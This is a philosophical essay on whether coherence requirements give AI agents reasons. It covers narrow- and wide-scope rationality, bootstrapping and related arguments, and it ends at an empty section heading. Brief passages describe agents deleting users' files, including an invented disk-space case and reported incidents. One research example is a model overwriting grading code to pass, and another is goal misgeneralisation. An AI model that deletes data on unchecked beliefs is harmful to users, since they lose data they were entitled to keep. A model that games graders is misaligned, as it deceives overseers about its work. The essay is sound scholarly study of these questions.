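# Whether requirements of coherence give AI agents normative reasons

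## Reasons, requirements of rationality and learned policies

A coherence requirement is a rule about how an agent's beliefs, intentions and other attitudes must fit together. Someone violates one if she believes both that the last train has left and that it has not. She also violates one if she intends to catch the train and believes that she must set off now to do so, but does not intend to set off. Philosophers commonly call such people irrational, but they dispute whether a person has any reason to be coherent or coherence only seems worth having from her own point of view.

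The debate over whether requirements of coherence give agents normative reasons goes back to work on human agents in the 1970s and 1980s. The same question now arises for AI agents, which are systems that use tools such as a web browser to pursue goals their users set, with little oversight. Their behaviour comes from training rather than from line-by-line programming, which complicates any claim about what they believe, what they aim to do and what they ought to do.

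### Reasons and rationality

A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an action or attitude. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) contrasts it with a motivating reason, the consideration that moves someone to act. Suppose a finance minister introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a normative reason for it and may also be her motivating reason. If she introduced it because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company, that is her motivating reason, but it doesn't count in favour of the tax.

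What you ought to do depends on how your reasons weigh against each other. If a joke is funny, you have a reason to tell it, and if it will embarrass someone, you have a reason not to. If the embarrassment outweighs the fun, you ought not to tell the joke, though you still have a reason to. If neither outweighs the other, you may tell it or not. "She has a reason to" is therefore a much weaker claim than "she ought to". A philosopher can hold that everyone has some reason to be coherent while granting that other reasons often outweigh it.

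Philosophers usually distinguish two kinds of rationality. Structural rationality, or coherence, means having attitudes that fit together, whether or not the evidence supports each one. Substantive rationality means having attitudes that one's reasons or evidence support well. A man who stakes his life savings on a horse is substantively irrational, because he has strong reasons not to bet, but his attitudes may still be perfectly coherent.

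The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) illustrates the difference between reasons and coherence through Ravi, who believes that all taxes are illegitimate and also that income taxes are legitimate. A left-liberal will think he has good reasons only for the second belief, and an anarcho-capitalist will think he has good reasons only for the first. Both can see, without knowing anything about his circumstances, that he cannot sensibly hold both beliefs. A critic can apply a structural standard without settling what is true, provided she can find out what the person's attitudes are.

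Some philosophers want to reserve the word "rational" for coherence alone. In *Reasons and rationality*, John Broome imagines that you ought to turn left, but strong, misleading evidence has convinced you that you ought to turn right. On the substantive reading, turning left would be rational, but Broome says no non-philosopher would call it that. The example counts against a reading on which rationality depends on all the facts, known or unknown. It has less force if substantive rationality depends only on your evidence, since turning right is then rational on both readings. Most epistemologists already use the word more widely, calling a person irrational for ignoring her evidence, however coherent she is.

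### Four coherence requirements

Of the many requirements that philosophers have proposed, four matter for the argument about AI agents.

Consistency of belief forbids believing both *p* and not-*p*. Stronger versions forbid any set of beliefs that cannot all be true, such as believing that you are a great cook, that great cooks never overcook eggs, and that you have overcooked the eggs. These stronger versions face two difficulties. First, some inconsistencies take a long proof to uncover, and it seems harsh to call a person irrational for missing one. Second, an author may believe every claim in her book and also believe, as she says in the preface, that the book surely contains a mistake. Her beliefs are inconsistent but seem quite sensible. Neither difficulty applies to the requirement not to believe both *p* and not-*p*.

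The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) defines an agent as means-end incoherent if it intends an end, believes that it will achieve the end only if it now intends a certain means, and does not now intend that means. This wording is more careful than usual and avoids counting some innocent cases as incoherent. A dentist who intends to pull a tooth, and knows that it will hurt, need not intend the pain, because she can pull the tooth without intending to hurt anyone. But she would be incoherent if she did not intend to use her instruments. A first-year doctoral student need not yet intend to hand in the final paperwork, because she can trust herself to form that intention when the time comes.

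The enkratic requirement is the requirement to intend what one believes one ought to do. Broome calls it enkrasia and states it in terms of reasons. If you believe that your reasons, taken together, require you to do something, you are not fully rational unless you intend to do it. Philosophers dispute whether requirements of this kind bind an agent only if it has the relevant beliefs. Failing to meet the enkratic requirement is called akrasia, or weakness of will. Nomy Arpaly, who thinks akrasia can be rational, gives the example of Huckleberry Finn, who believes he ought not to hide the escaped slave Jim but hides him anyway. She counts his decision as rational because it fits so well with his other attitudes.

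The last requirement concerns credences, which are degrees of belief expressed as numbers from 0 to 1. It says that they must obey the probability axioms. No credence may fall below 0, a logical truth gets 1, and when two claims cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other holds is the sum of the credences in each. Now "*p* or not-*p*" is a logical truth, and its two halves cannot both be true, so

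credence in *p* + credence in not-*p* = 1.

A person with a credence of 0.6 in *p* and 0.41 in not-*p* breaks the rule that the two must sum to 1. The fault may be purely structural, lying in the combination rather than in either credence. If her evidence permits a credence of either 0.6 or 0.59 in *p*, each of her two credences is reasonable on its own.

### Gin and petrol

An agent can meet the requirements of coherence and still have no reason to do what it is about to do. Bernard Williams gives the standard case in *Internal and external reasons* (1979). A man wants a gin and tonic and believes that the liquid in front of him is gin, but it is petrol. His intention to mix it with tonic and drink it is coherent with his desire and belief, but he has no reason to do so.

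Williams thinks it is more natural to say that the man has no reason to drink, although the man thinks he does. On Williams's view, a desire gives no reason for an act when the belief connecting the two is false. He is still drawn to the opposite answer because, if the man drinks, his desire and belief explain the act just as they would if the stuff were gin. Williams also holds that the man would be acting rationally "relative to his false belief".

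The man's beliefs are consistent, he intends the means to his end, and he intends what he thinks he ought to do. If he believed this bottle was his only way to a gin and tonic and still intended to have one, but for no reason failed to intend to pour, he would be incoherent but much better off.

Williams's case does not depend on his contested view that a person's reasons are tied to that person's own motivations. The petrol would fail to satisfy the man's own desire. Coherence and reasons can also diverge when no one has made a factual mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on instrumental rationality describes a madman who wants a nuclear war above all else and knows that he must press a certain button to start one. Intending to press it makes him coherent. But if what one ought to do depends on what is of value, and not on what one happens to want, it presumably isn't true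 that he ought to intend it.

Facts that nobody could have known complicate the question of what you ought to do. In an example from Judith Thomson, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on reasons for action, flipping your light switch will, by a freak coincidence, badly burn your neighbour. The burn seems to count heavily against flipping the switch, yet many people find it hard to accept that you ought not to flip it when you couldn't have foreseen the harm. Some philosophers conclude that only available reasons, those your evidence gives you access to, bear on what you ought to do. Others distinguish two kinds of "ought", one relative to all the facts and one relative to what you know or believe.

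### Assessing, binding and giving a reason

When people ask whether an AI system "should" be coherent, they may be asking whether someone can use the standard to assess the system, whether the standard binds the system, or whether the system has a reason to meet it. Broome's example of fashion helps distinguish these questions. Fashion, he says, currently forbids men to wear bell-bottom trousers. A museum visitor can apply that rule to the portrait of a Tudor courtier, but the courtier was never subject to it. A man today is subject to it and is unfashionable if he wears bell-bottoms, but that leaves open whether he has any reason to change.

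According to *Normative and Descriptive Rationality* (2018), when AI researchers call a system rational, they compare its behavior with a benchmark. One can assess even a chess program or a thermostat this way.

A rule of coherence can bind a thing only if it has attitudes that could cohere or clash. *Are language models rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a toaster, which is arational because the norms of rationality do not apply to it. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational, since she is subject to those norms and falls short of them. The paper also notes that "rational" sometimes means only "working properly", a sense in which a good toaster would qualify. The sense that matters for coherence concerns a system's internal states and how they produce its behaviour. Whether AI systems have beliefs in the full sense is contested, so the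 neutral term "belief-like state" is useful for any internal state that represents the world and guides output.

Something may be subject to a standard of coherence and still have no reason to meet it. Coherence could be a standard of proper functioning, as a steady beat is for a heart. The patient and the doctor have reasons to correct a fluttering heart, but the heart itself has no reason to beat steadily. Likewise, developers might have good reasons to want a coherent AI agent even if the agent itself has no reason to be coherent.

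### Training objective and learned policy

A modern AI system is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections whose varying strengths are called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes training as a long series of adjustments to these weights. The network produces an output, and an algorithm measures how far the output falls short and changes the weights so that the network does better. A language model is trained in stages, starting with pre-training, in which it learns to predict how text continues across huge quantities of text. Developers then fine-tune it on chosen examples, and in reinforcement learning they reward outputs they want and penalise outputs they don't.

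The training objective is the measure used to adjust the network, and the learned policy is the mapping from inputs to outputs that results. The objective acts on the network from outside, so developers can discard it once training ends and the policy will run exactly as before. The two are easy to confuse because it is natural to describe a system as "trying to" get whatever its developers rewarded.

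In the essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner argues that rewarding an agent for picking up trash strengthens whatever in it recognises trash and goes after it. The agent need not come to value the reward. A contributor to the online discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target* gives a very simple example. A small network takes no input and makes one choice, left or right. During training, left earns a reward of 1 and right earns 0, so the adjustments strengthen the choice of left until the network always makes it. If someone swaps the rewards after training stops, the network still chooses left, because it never had a state that represented the reward and so cannot detect the change.

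A richer policy may pursue a goal, but not necessarily the one its designer intended. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes how this failure, known as goal misgeneralisation, can happen. If a proxy goal and the intended goal call for much the same behaviour throughout training, a policy that pursues the proxy earns about the same reward as one that pursues the intended goal. The difference shows only when the system meets a situation where the two goals call for different behaviour.

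Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, show how much a training objective can leave undetermined about an agent's choices. They trained small networks to find a coloured shape, such as a red cross, in a maze. In the basic set-up, each training maze held one object, so the agents were never rewarded for choosing one object over another. They then placed the agents in mazes with two objects, in 276 pairings, and ran each pairing 100 times to see which object the agent reached first. The choices came close to a single ranking: scores fitted to some of the pairings predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the rest. When the researchers trained agents on a second goal, a preference for features of the first often survived, even where the second goal lacked those features. The objective had fixed neither the ranking nor these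 leftover preferences. However, these are toy mazes, and an orderly ranking shows only that the agents' behaviour is coherent, not what internal states produce it.

In language models too, the same training signal can produce different policies. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* deals with training signals that mistakenly reward misbehaviour, such as overwriting the code that grades an answer instead of solving the problem. The researchers had a model generate answers under prompts that discouraged the misbehaviour, then trained it on those answers as if the prompts had permitted the misbehaviour. The model learned less of the misbehaviour, although the signal was as flawed as before.

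A capable system's policy might both represent its objective and pursue it, but one cannot infer the policy's goals or beliefs from the objective alone.

### A constructed example: freeing disk space

In an invented case, a user tells a software agent to free 50 gigabytes on her laptop. The agent searches the drive and represents one folder as holding only temporary files, with a credence of 0.97 that it does and 0.03 that it does not. It represents deleting the folder as the only way to free enough space and as what it ought to do, and it intends to delete it. In fact, the folder holds the only copy of the user's research data.

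In version A, all the evidence available to the agent supports its view of the folder, including the folder's name, the file names and the user's own notes.

In version B, the agent has the same evidence plus a log in its context (the text that the model takes in as it works). The log records that the user moved her data into that folder last week and kept no other copy. The agent has not used the log, and none of its belief-like states reflects the log's contents.

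Users report mishaps roughly like this. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* relays a developer's account of an agent that mistook his home folder for a misplaced backup and erased it. Landymore's *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to “Organize” Wife’s PC* describes another agent that deleted fifteen years of family photographs from a folder it had treated as empty, though the photographs were later recovered.

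The invented agent meets all four coherence requirements in both versions. Its belief-like states are consistent, its credences sum to 1, it intends the means it represents as necessary to its ends, and it intends what it represents itself as obliged to do. These states all belong to the learned policy, and the training objective, perhaps a reward for finishing tasks, need not be among them.

The versions differ in substantive rationality. The agent's view of the folder is well supported in A and badly supported in B, where the log is stronger evidence than a folder name and some old notes. The fact that this is the only copy is a reason against deletion in both versions, if facts beyond an agent's evidence can be reasons for the agent and if an AI agent can have reasons at all. Someone who checked only whether the agent's states were coherent would allow the deletion in both versions.

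## Whether coherence binds an agent only on condition of its own beliefs

Just before the disk-space agent forms the intention to delete the folder, it already represents the deletion as what it ought to do. It does not yet meet the enkratic requirement, and it can do so either by forming the intention or by giving up the view that it ought to delete the folder. Philosophers disagree about whether rationality requires the agent to form the intention or only to do one of the two. If rationality requires the intention, a mistaken belief is enough to create a requirement to act on it.

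### Narrow and wide scope

To state the two positions exactly, let φ stand for any act, and write B for "she believes that", O for "she ought to", I for "she intends to" and R for "rationality requires". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on structural rationality gives the enkratic requirement in these two forms:

- Narrow scope: BOφ → R(Iφ). If she believes that she ought to φ, then rationality requires her to intend to φ.
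- Wide scope: R(BOφ → Iφ). Rationality requires of her that, if she believes that she ought to φ, then she intends to φ.

The scope of R is the part of the sentence that R governs. In the narrow form, R governs only the intention, and the belief is a condition outside it. In the wide form, R governs the whole conditional, which is false only when she has the belief and lacks the intention. The wide form is therefore equivalent to R¬(BOφ ∧ ¬Iφ), which means that rationality requires her not to believe that she ought to φ while failing to intend to φ.

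| Her attitudes | Narrow scope | Wide scope |
|---|---|---|
| Believes she ought to φ, intends to φ | Requires the intention, and she complies | She complies |
| Believes she ought to φ, does not intend to φ | Requires the intention, and she fails | She fails |
| Lacks the belief, intends to φ | Requires nothing | She complies |
| Lacks the belief, does not intend to φ | Requires nothing | She complies |

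An agent who violates either the narrow-scope or the wide-scope form violates both, so either one is enough to tell whether an agent is incoherent. The forms differ on what rationality requires of an agent who already has the belief. Christine Korsgaard, Mark Schroeder and Niko Kolodny have defended narrow scope, and John Broome, Michael Bratman and R. Jay Wallace have defended wide scope.

### Detaching a requirement from a belief

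The encyclopedia's example is Ava, an environmental activist who has come to believe that she ought to extinguish all human life. Let φ be extinguishing all human life. The narrow form then gives:

1. BOφ → R(Iφ)
2. BOφ
3. Therefore, R(Iφ)

This is modus ponens, the inference from "if *p* then *q*" and "*p*" to "*q*". Philosophers call the step detachment because the rational requirement in line 3, that Ava intend to extinguish all human life, no longer has a condition attached.

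The same steps fail with the wide form:

1. R(BOφ → Iφ)
2. BOφ
3. Therefore, R(Iφ)

Modus ponens needs the conditional itself as a premise, but in line 1 the conditional is only what rationality requires to be true. Line 2 is that Ava has the belief, not that rationality requires her to have it. She can satisfy the requirement in line 1 by giving up the belief, so the premises don't imply that rationality requires her to have the intention.

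Reaching line 3 would take a further rule, factual detachment: if *p* is true, and rationality requires that if *p* then *q*, then rationality requires *q*. Broome (2005), in *Have We Reason to Do as Rationality Requires?*, compares inferences of this kind with a recognised fallacy about necessity. Necessarily, if Ava is a widow, she has been married. But if she is a widow, it doesn't follow that she has necessarily been married, since she could have stayed single all her life.

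Now let φ be deleting the folder, and replace Ava's beliefs with the disk-space agent's belief-like states. On the narrow form, rationality requires the agent to intend the deletion both in version A and in version B, where it has overlooked the log about the user's data. On the wide form, rationality requires only that the agent not hold the view that it ought to delete the folder while lacking the intention to do so. The evidence can settle whether to form the intention or give up the view. In version A the evidence supports the view, so the agent has grounds to keep it and form the intention. In version B the log is a good ground for giving up the view, and the agent would be coherent if it did so.

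An agent that gave up its belief after reading the log would not violate the narrow form either, because that requirement applies only while the agent holds the belief. But while it still held the belief, rationality would require it to have an intention that its own evidence counts against.

### Bootstrapping

A requirement to intend something terrible may sound bad enough, but so far it is only a requirement of rationality, and Ava might have no reason to meet it. The bootstrapping argument adds the claim that rationality gives reasons:

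1. If Ava believes that she ought to end human life, rationality requires her to intend to end it.
2. Ava believes that she ought to end human life.
3. So rationality requires her to intend to end it.
4. If rationality requires something of an agent, the agent has a reason to do it.
5. So Ava has a reason to intend to end human life.

Almost everyone in the debate rejects the conclusion, because Ava seems to have created a reason just by holding a crazy belief. Broome credits Bratman's book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) with the point that nobody can bootstrap a reason into existence this way. *In Defense of the Wide-Scope Instrumental Principle* (Rippon 2011) describes the same threat for intentions. If people have reason to take the known, necessary means to the ends they intend, then intending any end, however they arrived at it, seems to give them reasons. Beliefs can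 produce an even odder result, because every proposition entails itself. If believing something gave you a reason to believe whatever it entails, every belief would supply a reason for itself.

One can avoid the conclusion by rejecting premise 1 and adopting wide scope, or by keeping premise 1 and rejecting premise 4. Kolodny does the latter. He thinks rationality requires the intention but that this requirement gives Ava no reason to form it.

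One could also accept a weaker version of the conclusion. Way, in *Defending the Wide-Scope Approach to Instrumental Reason*, imagines that you are at a fair, intend to ride the rollercoaster and believe that you must stand in line to do so. It would be implausible to infer that you ought to intend to stand in line, because perhaps you ought not to be at the fair. It is much less implausible that you have *a* reason to intend to stand in line. But Way objects that this weaker principle doesn't explain what is wrong with intending to ride and not intending to stand in line, since people can properly fail to do what they have some reason to do when they have stronger reasons to do something else. A wide-scope "ought" avoids the problems of both narrow-scope principles, the one about what you ought to do and the one about what you have some reason to do. It prohibits intending to ride without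 intending to stand in line, but doesn't imply that you ought to intend to stand in line.

### The symmetry objection

The wide-scope form treats every way out of incoherence alike. That seems right in Ava's case, since nobody would call her irrational for dropping her belief. But a man might believe that he ought to tell his wife about a debt and not intend to tell her. He notices that he lacks the intention and concludes that he never had to tell her. He is now coherent, and on the wide-scope form he has complied just as fully as if he had formed the intention. Schroeder and Kolodny object that forming an intention because you believe you ought to act seems more rational than dropping the belief because you lack the intention.

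There are three ways to stop violating the means-end requirement, and they don't seem equally good either. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping*, Kolodny and John Brunero note that giving up the belief that the means is necessary seems less rational than intending the means or dropping the end. Dropping the end may look more like escaping the requirement than complying with it.

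Broome, Way and Brunero reply that separate rules, not the enkratic requirement, are meant to govern how people revise their attitudes. These rules permit or prohibit basing one attitude on another. One permits you to base an intention to φ on the belief that you ought to φ. Another prohibits you from dropping that belief on the basis that you do not intend to φ. The man with the debt breaks this second rule, although he no longer has a combination of attitudes that the enkratic requirement bans. Kolodny disagrees because he thinks the requirement itself must reflect which attitudes it is rational to base on which.

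The reply answers the objection without allowing detachment again. A permission to form an intention is not a requirement to form it, so Ava still doesn't have to intend anything terrible. Defenders of wide scope must accept a less tidy theory, with rules about what attitudes may be based on as well as bans on combinations of attitudes. But those rules seem necessary anyway. The disk-space agent would be responding to evidence if it gave up its view because of the log, but something would have gone wrong if it gave up the view only because it had formed no intention to delete, even though it would end up with the same attitudes in both cases.

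### Reasons for any helpful means

Wide scope stops anyone from detaching a requirement. Joseph Raz argues that it doesn't stop them from detaching a reason, once they hold that there is a reason to be coherent. Raz (2005), in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, directs the argument at the means-end requirement, but it carries over to Ava:

1. Ava has a reason to be such that she either does not believe that she ought to end human life or intends to end it.
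2. People have a reason to do whatever would bring them into conformity with the reasons they have.
3. Intending to end human life would bring Ava into conformity with the reason in line 1.
4. So Ava has a reason to intend to end human life.

The argument equally gives her a reason to drop the belief. Raz adds that she has no reason to do both, because once she has done one, the reason for the other lapses. He also accepts that the argument doesn't show that she *ought* to form the intention, since other considerations may favour dropping the belief. But he objects to the conclusion that she has even a reason to form it. He concludes that we have no reason to satisfy each particular requirement of this kind, though we do have reason to be rational agents in general.

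Broome rejects line 2. Suppose you have a reason to avoid feeling hungry this afternoon, and no other reason outweighs it. A good lunch is on the table. Eating it would keep you from feeling hungry, and so would killing yourself. It plainly doesn't follow that you have a reason to kill yourself. Broome thinks that the prospect of avoiding hunger by dying doesn't count even slightly against your reason to stay alive. So a reason to do one of two things is not always a reason to do each. Ava may therefore have a reason to drop her belief without having any reason to form the intention.

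Raz answers in *Instrumental Rationality: A Reprise* (2005) that the lunch example doesn't prove its point. Whether there is a reason for an act doesn't normally depend on whether there are reasons against it, and the existence of a better way to achieve something doesn't show that there is no reason to take a worse one. Perhaps you do have a reason in the lunch case, but it is so heavily outweighed that mentioning it would mislead, because people who say "there is a reason to do this" usually mean a fairly weighty one.

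This defence weakens Raz's own argument. If tiny, outweighed reasons for dreadful acts are harmless in the lunch case, a defender of wide scope can accept one in Ava's case too. Kolodny and Brunero point this out, and Schroeder had already argued this way. But whether Ava's reason is tiny depends on how strong the reason to be coherent is. On Raz's account, the reasons for the two ways of complying are equally stringent, so if coherence matters a great deal, Ava has a substantial reason to intend to end human life, even though far stronger reasons outweigh it.

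Raz also notes that "you ought to do A or B" is sometimes true only because there is a reason for A, in which case it gives no reason for B. The supposed reason for coherence, by contrast, favours no particular way of becoming coherent. This qualification keeps his principle from implying that every true statement of that form gives a reason for both A and B. But it doesn't help with Broome's lunch example, where the reason is to avoid hunger by whatever means, so the example still seems to count against the principle.

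### Beliefs that an agent cannot give up

Kieran Setiya's argument needs only the weaker and more plausible principle that if you ought to do something, you ought to take the necessary means. If you ought to catch a train, and can catch it only by leaving now, you ought to leave now. The lunch example is no objection to this principle, because when you could avoid hunger by either eating or dying, neither is necessary.

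Kolodny and Brunero present the argument through a ruler who intends to stay in power and believes that he will do so only if he intends to kill his rival. Suppose that he is psychologically unable to alter either attitude. The argument then runs:

1. The ruler ought to drop his end, revise his belief or intend to kill his rival.
2. He cannot drop the end or revise the belief.
3. So intending to kill his rival is a necessary means to doing what he ought to do.
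4. If you ought to do something, you ought to take the necessary means to it.
5. So the ruler ought to intend to kill his rival.

A parallel argument replaces "ought" with "has a reason". If Ava cannot give up her belief, that belief gives her a reason to intend to end human life. Similarly, if the disk-space agent in version B could not revise its view of the folder, it would have a reason to intend the deletion, assuming it can have reasons at all.

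Broome rejects line 4. Benjamin Kiesewetter has defended the principle used in that line, but *Transmission Failures* (2017) argues that his defence relies on two other principles that hold only with qualifications. A flaw in one defence doesn't refute the principle, though, and anyone who rejects it has to explain why it seems to work so well for trains.

Bratman denies that we always have a reason to be coherent, though he does not dispute the principle. In *Intention, Practical Rationality, and Self-Governance* he argues that we normally have a reason to be coherent because we have a reason to govern our own lives. Someone who can't change an end cannot govern himself in that area. The ruler therefore has no reason of self-governance to be coherent about staying in power, so no such reason carries over to the means.

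Bratman acknowledges two difficulties. The first is that the ruler would still be irrational if he kept his end and his belief without intending the means, so Bratman has to concede that rationality sometimes requires agents to be coherent when they have no reason to be. The second, which Brunero emphasizes, is that being stuck with an end need not prevent self-governance. If the ruler doesn't know that he is stuck, reflects carefully and decides to intend the killing, he seems to be governing himself. By Bratman's account he then has the reason, and Setiya's argument applies again. In *Ambivalence, Incoherence, and Self-Governance*, Brunero objects more broadly that some incoherent people still have a settled position on the matter, so Bratman's account does not supply a reason in every case.

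Nadeem Hussain's view in *The Requirements of Rationality* (2007) suggests a different way to block the argument. Hussain holds that rational requirements govern only reasoning, so they do not apply when an agent is not reasoning or cannot reason. If the ruler's fixed attitudes make him unable to reason, the requirement itself does not apply to him, and not just the reason to meet it. But an agent who cannot give up a belief may still be able to reason from it. The ruler is reasoning when he works out that he must intend to kill his rival, however fixed his starting points are.

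Way concedes more to the critics, agreeing that their objections defeat the standard wide-scope view, on which a rational requirement is something you ought to do. But he thinks the objections depend on an assumption about what kind of reason there is to be coherent. If someone offers you a million dollars to intend to drink an unpleasant toxin, the prize is a benefit of having the intention, not of drinking. Way calls this a state-given reason, though many philosophers deny that it is a reason to intend anything. By contrast, the fact that the toxin will make you sick is an object-given reason, because it concerns what you would intend to do.

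According to Way, the transmission arguments depend on the assumption that the reason to be coherent is state-given, so a wide-scope view based on object-given reasons can avoid them. He admits that it is very unclear what object-given reason could count against means-end incoherence in all circumstances. He keeps the ban on means-end incoherence but gives up the claim that you always ought to obey it.

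Setiya's argument is harder to resist than Raz's because it relies on a much weaker principle about means. But both arguments start from the assumption that there is a reason, or an "ought", in favour of coherence. Neither shows that the wide-scope requirement itself yields a requirement to intend something terrible. Raz and Kolodny can therefore treat the problem as evidence that coherence doesn't always give reasons. Broome, who used to write as if it did, now says he knows of no convincing argument either way.

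### One moment or a stretch of time

None of the forms so far specifies when the agent has each attitude. A synchronic requirement concerns attitudes at a single time. For example, if Ava believes at noon that she ought to φ, rationality requires her to intend at noon to φ. A diachronic requirement links attitudes at different times, so her belief at noon might require her to have the intention at 12:05.

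People need time to adjust, which counts in favour of diachronic requirements. Raz gives the example of a man who believes he can give up smoking only by stopping as soon as he adopts that plan. Raz denies that the man is irrational while he is still building up the resolve to adopt it. But nobody has found a principled way to say how long an agent may take, since that depends on the agent and the circumstances.

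Adding times also causes trouble for wide scope. Suppose that rationality requires the disk-space agent either not to believe at noon that it ought to delete the folder or to intend at five past to delete it. The agent has the belief at noon, but gives it up at three minutes past after reading the log. It can't change what it believed at noon, so it can now comply only by intending the deletion anyway. If it responds to what it has learned by not intending the deletion, it violates the requirement. Defenders of wide scope have proposed other diachronic formulations, but it remains controversial whether any of them lets the agent comply either by dropping the belief or by forming the intention without turning back into a synchronic requirement.

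A further question is whether requirements govern states or processes. A state requirement concerns which attitudes an agent has, and a process requirement concerns how it forms, keeps or drops them. Kolodny favours process requirements because he thinks that only they can guide an agent's responses. Every process takes time, so every process requirement is diachronic, but a diachronic requirement may concern only states at two different times. Wishful thinking is a clear case of a faulty process. A woman may coherently believe that her test results will be good and want them to be, but forming the belief because of the wish seems irrational. Defenders of wide scope answer the symmetry objection with rules about basing, which also concern processes. They can therefore agree with Kolodny that there are process requirements while holding that there are state requirements too.

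### A trigger or a ban

On the narrow-scope reading, the claim that coherence binds an agent "conditionally on its own beliefs" means that a belief triggers a requirement. Before Ava came to believe that she ought to end human life, rationality did not require her to have any particular intention about it. Her belief created the requirement, and if she gives up the belief, the requirement no longer applies.

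On the wide-scope reading, the requirement is not conditional on the agent's beliefs. Rationality forbids everyone to combine that belief with the lack of the matching intention, and it forbade Ava to do so even before she had ever thought about ending human life. Her belief only removes one of the ways of complying for as long as she keeps it. Suppose someone asks whether rationality requires the disk-space agent to intend to delete the folder. A defender of narrow scope will say yes, given what the agent believes. A defender of wide scope will say that the agent must either form that intention or stop believing that it ought to delete the folder, and that someone would have to look at the log to find out which.

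## Whether there is any reason to be coherent

Narrow scope and wide scope are views about what rationality requires, and neither settles whether you have any reason to comply. Two articles from 2005 challenged philosophers to show that you do. Niko Kolodny argued in *Why Be Rational?* that requirements of coherence do not, as such, give anyone reasons. Broome, in *Does rationality give us reasons?*, concluded only that we have no grounds for thinking they do.

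### What a yes would mean

Like the rules of fashion, requirements of rationality could apply to you without giving you any reason to meet them. Broome (2007), in *Is rationality normative?*, distinguishes three claims that someone might make about rationality:

- Strong: if rationality requires you to do something, you ought to do it because rationality requires it.
- Medium: if rationality requires you to do something, that fact is a reason for you to do it, though other reasons may outweigh it.
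- Weak: if rationality requires you to do something, you have some reason to do it, but the reason may be something other than the requirement.

Each claim covers every possible case, including odd ones. Suppose you could prevent a war by believing a contradiction. On the strong claim, you still ought not to believe it. On the medium claim, the irrationality of believing it is a reason not to, but preventing the war may matter more. The strong claim entails the medium one, which entails the weak one, so an argument that fails to establish even the weak claim can't establish the others. Broome is inclined to believe the medium claim, but he can't find an argument even for the weak one.

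Many philosophers expect that there is a reason to be coherent, because calling someone irrational is a criticism. Hussain points out that if you call a man irrational and then assure him that you didn't mean anything was wrong with his attitudes, he will be baffled. Alex Worsnip, who defends the importance of coherence, worries that if facts about rationality had no bearing on what anyone ought to think or do, it would be hard to see in what sense rationality could require anything.

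### Kolodny's three grounds for doubt

Kolodny's first ground for doubting that coherence requirements give reasons is bootstrapping. He argues that at least some of these requirements have narrow scope, so if they gave reasons, Ava's belief that she ought to end human life would give her a reason to intend to end it.

Kolodny also doubts that anyone can say what reason there is to be coherent. Coherence often helps people to reach true beliefs, but someone who reasons impeccably from false premises may end up with more false beliefs than before. It also often helps people to get what they want, but that is bad for them if what they want is harmful. Coherence doesn't seem worth having for its own sake either. Kolodny calls it "psychic tidiness" and finds it outlandish to rank it with pleasure, friendship and knowledge.

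The remaining ground for doubt is that people don't seem to reason from coherence. *Is Rationality Normative for Reasoning?* (Brown 2024) gives an example. Suppose you believe that all the evidence points to the economy shrinking next quarter, and so you believe that it will shrink. You don't treat the fit between these two beliefs as a further reason for the second. Once you have settled what the evidence supports, the fit seems superfluous, and it isn't clear that anyone could hold a belief on that basis. If coherence gave us reasons, we would expect people to reason from them.

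Kolodny explains why there seems to be a reason to be coherent by appealing to how things look to the irrational person. Other philosophers have tried to find an actual reason.

### Coherence usually pays

Broome thinks that if there is a reason to be coherent, it probably lies in what coherence helps us achieve. In one well-known version of this idea, a clever opponent can lead an incoherent agent into bets or trades that are sure to lose money. Broome's own, broader version is that being rational seems a good way to do and believe many of the things we ought to.

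This doesn't give you a reason to meet every requirement on every occasion. Suppose you ought to sell your car but believe that you ought not to. If you intend what you believe you ought to do, you will probably keep it. A defender of wide scope can reply that you could also meet the requirement by giving up the mistaken belief, which would be an improvement. But Levy (2018), in *Does the Normative Question about Rationality Rest on a Mistake?*, describes a case where no way of becoming coherent need be an improvement. You intend to go on holiday and believe that you will go only if you intend to call the travel agent, but you don't intend to call. The pleasure of the trip counts in favour of both going and calling, and the work piling up on your desk counts equally against both. You have no reason to doubt that you need the agent. You could become coherent by giving up your intention to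 go, forming an intention to call or revising your belief, but your reasons don't favour any of these over staying as you are.

Broome therefore turns from single requirements to the rational faculty, his term for the abilities and dispositions that cause people to meet many of them. Having this faculty may well be part of the best means psychologically possible for us of achieving much of what we ought to achieve. If so, it is plausible that we ought to have it. To test whether this depends on the faculty's results, Broome imagines a world in which careful thinkers tend to form wrong beliefs and do the wrong things, while people who believe whatever comes into their heads do well. It doesn't seem that anyone there ought to have the rational faculty.

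But a reason to have the faculty need not be a reason for everything the faculty causes. Suppose you ought to take a drug for a serious disease, and the drug makes you unsteady on your feet. That doesn't give you a reason to be unsteady. In the same way, you might have no reason to keep the car even if you have every reason to be the sort of person who generally does what she believes she ought to do.

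Broome also tries replacing the causal link with a logical one. Being fully rational means, by definition, meeting every requirement, so if you ought to be fully rational, perhaps you have a reason to meet each of them. But nobody can be fully rational. And if we allow impossible ideals, full rationality isn't the most useful one, since you would achieve more by breaking a few requirements in cases like the car.

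Broome can use the argument to explain why "irrational" is a criticism. An incoherent attitude is evidence that you lack the rational faculty, or have too little of it, and you may be someone who ought to have it. A critic can then be right to find fault with you even if you had no reason to be coherent on that occasion. So the fact that we criticise people for incoherence is weaker support for the claim that coherence must always give reasons.

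None of these philosophers was writing about AI, so the implications of their answers for AI have to be inferred. Broome's answer would apply to an AI system only if the system itself ought to achieve certain things and coherence helped it achieve them. Benefits to its developers would not be enough.

### Being an agent

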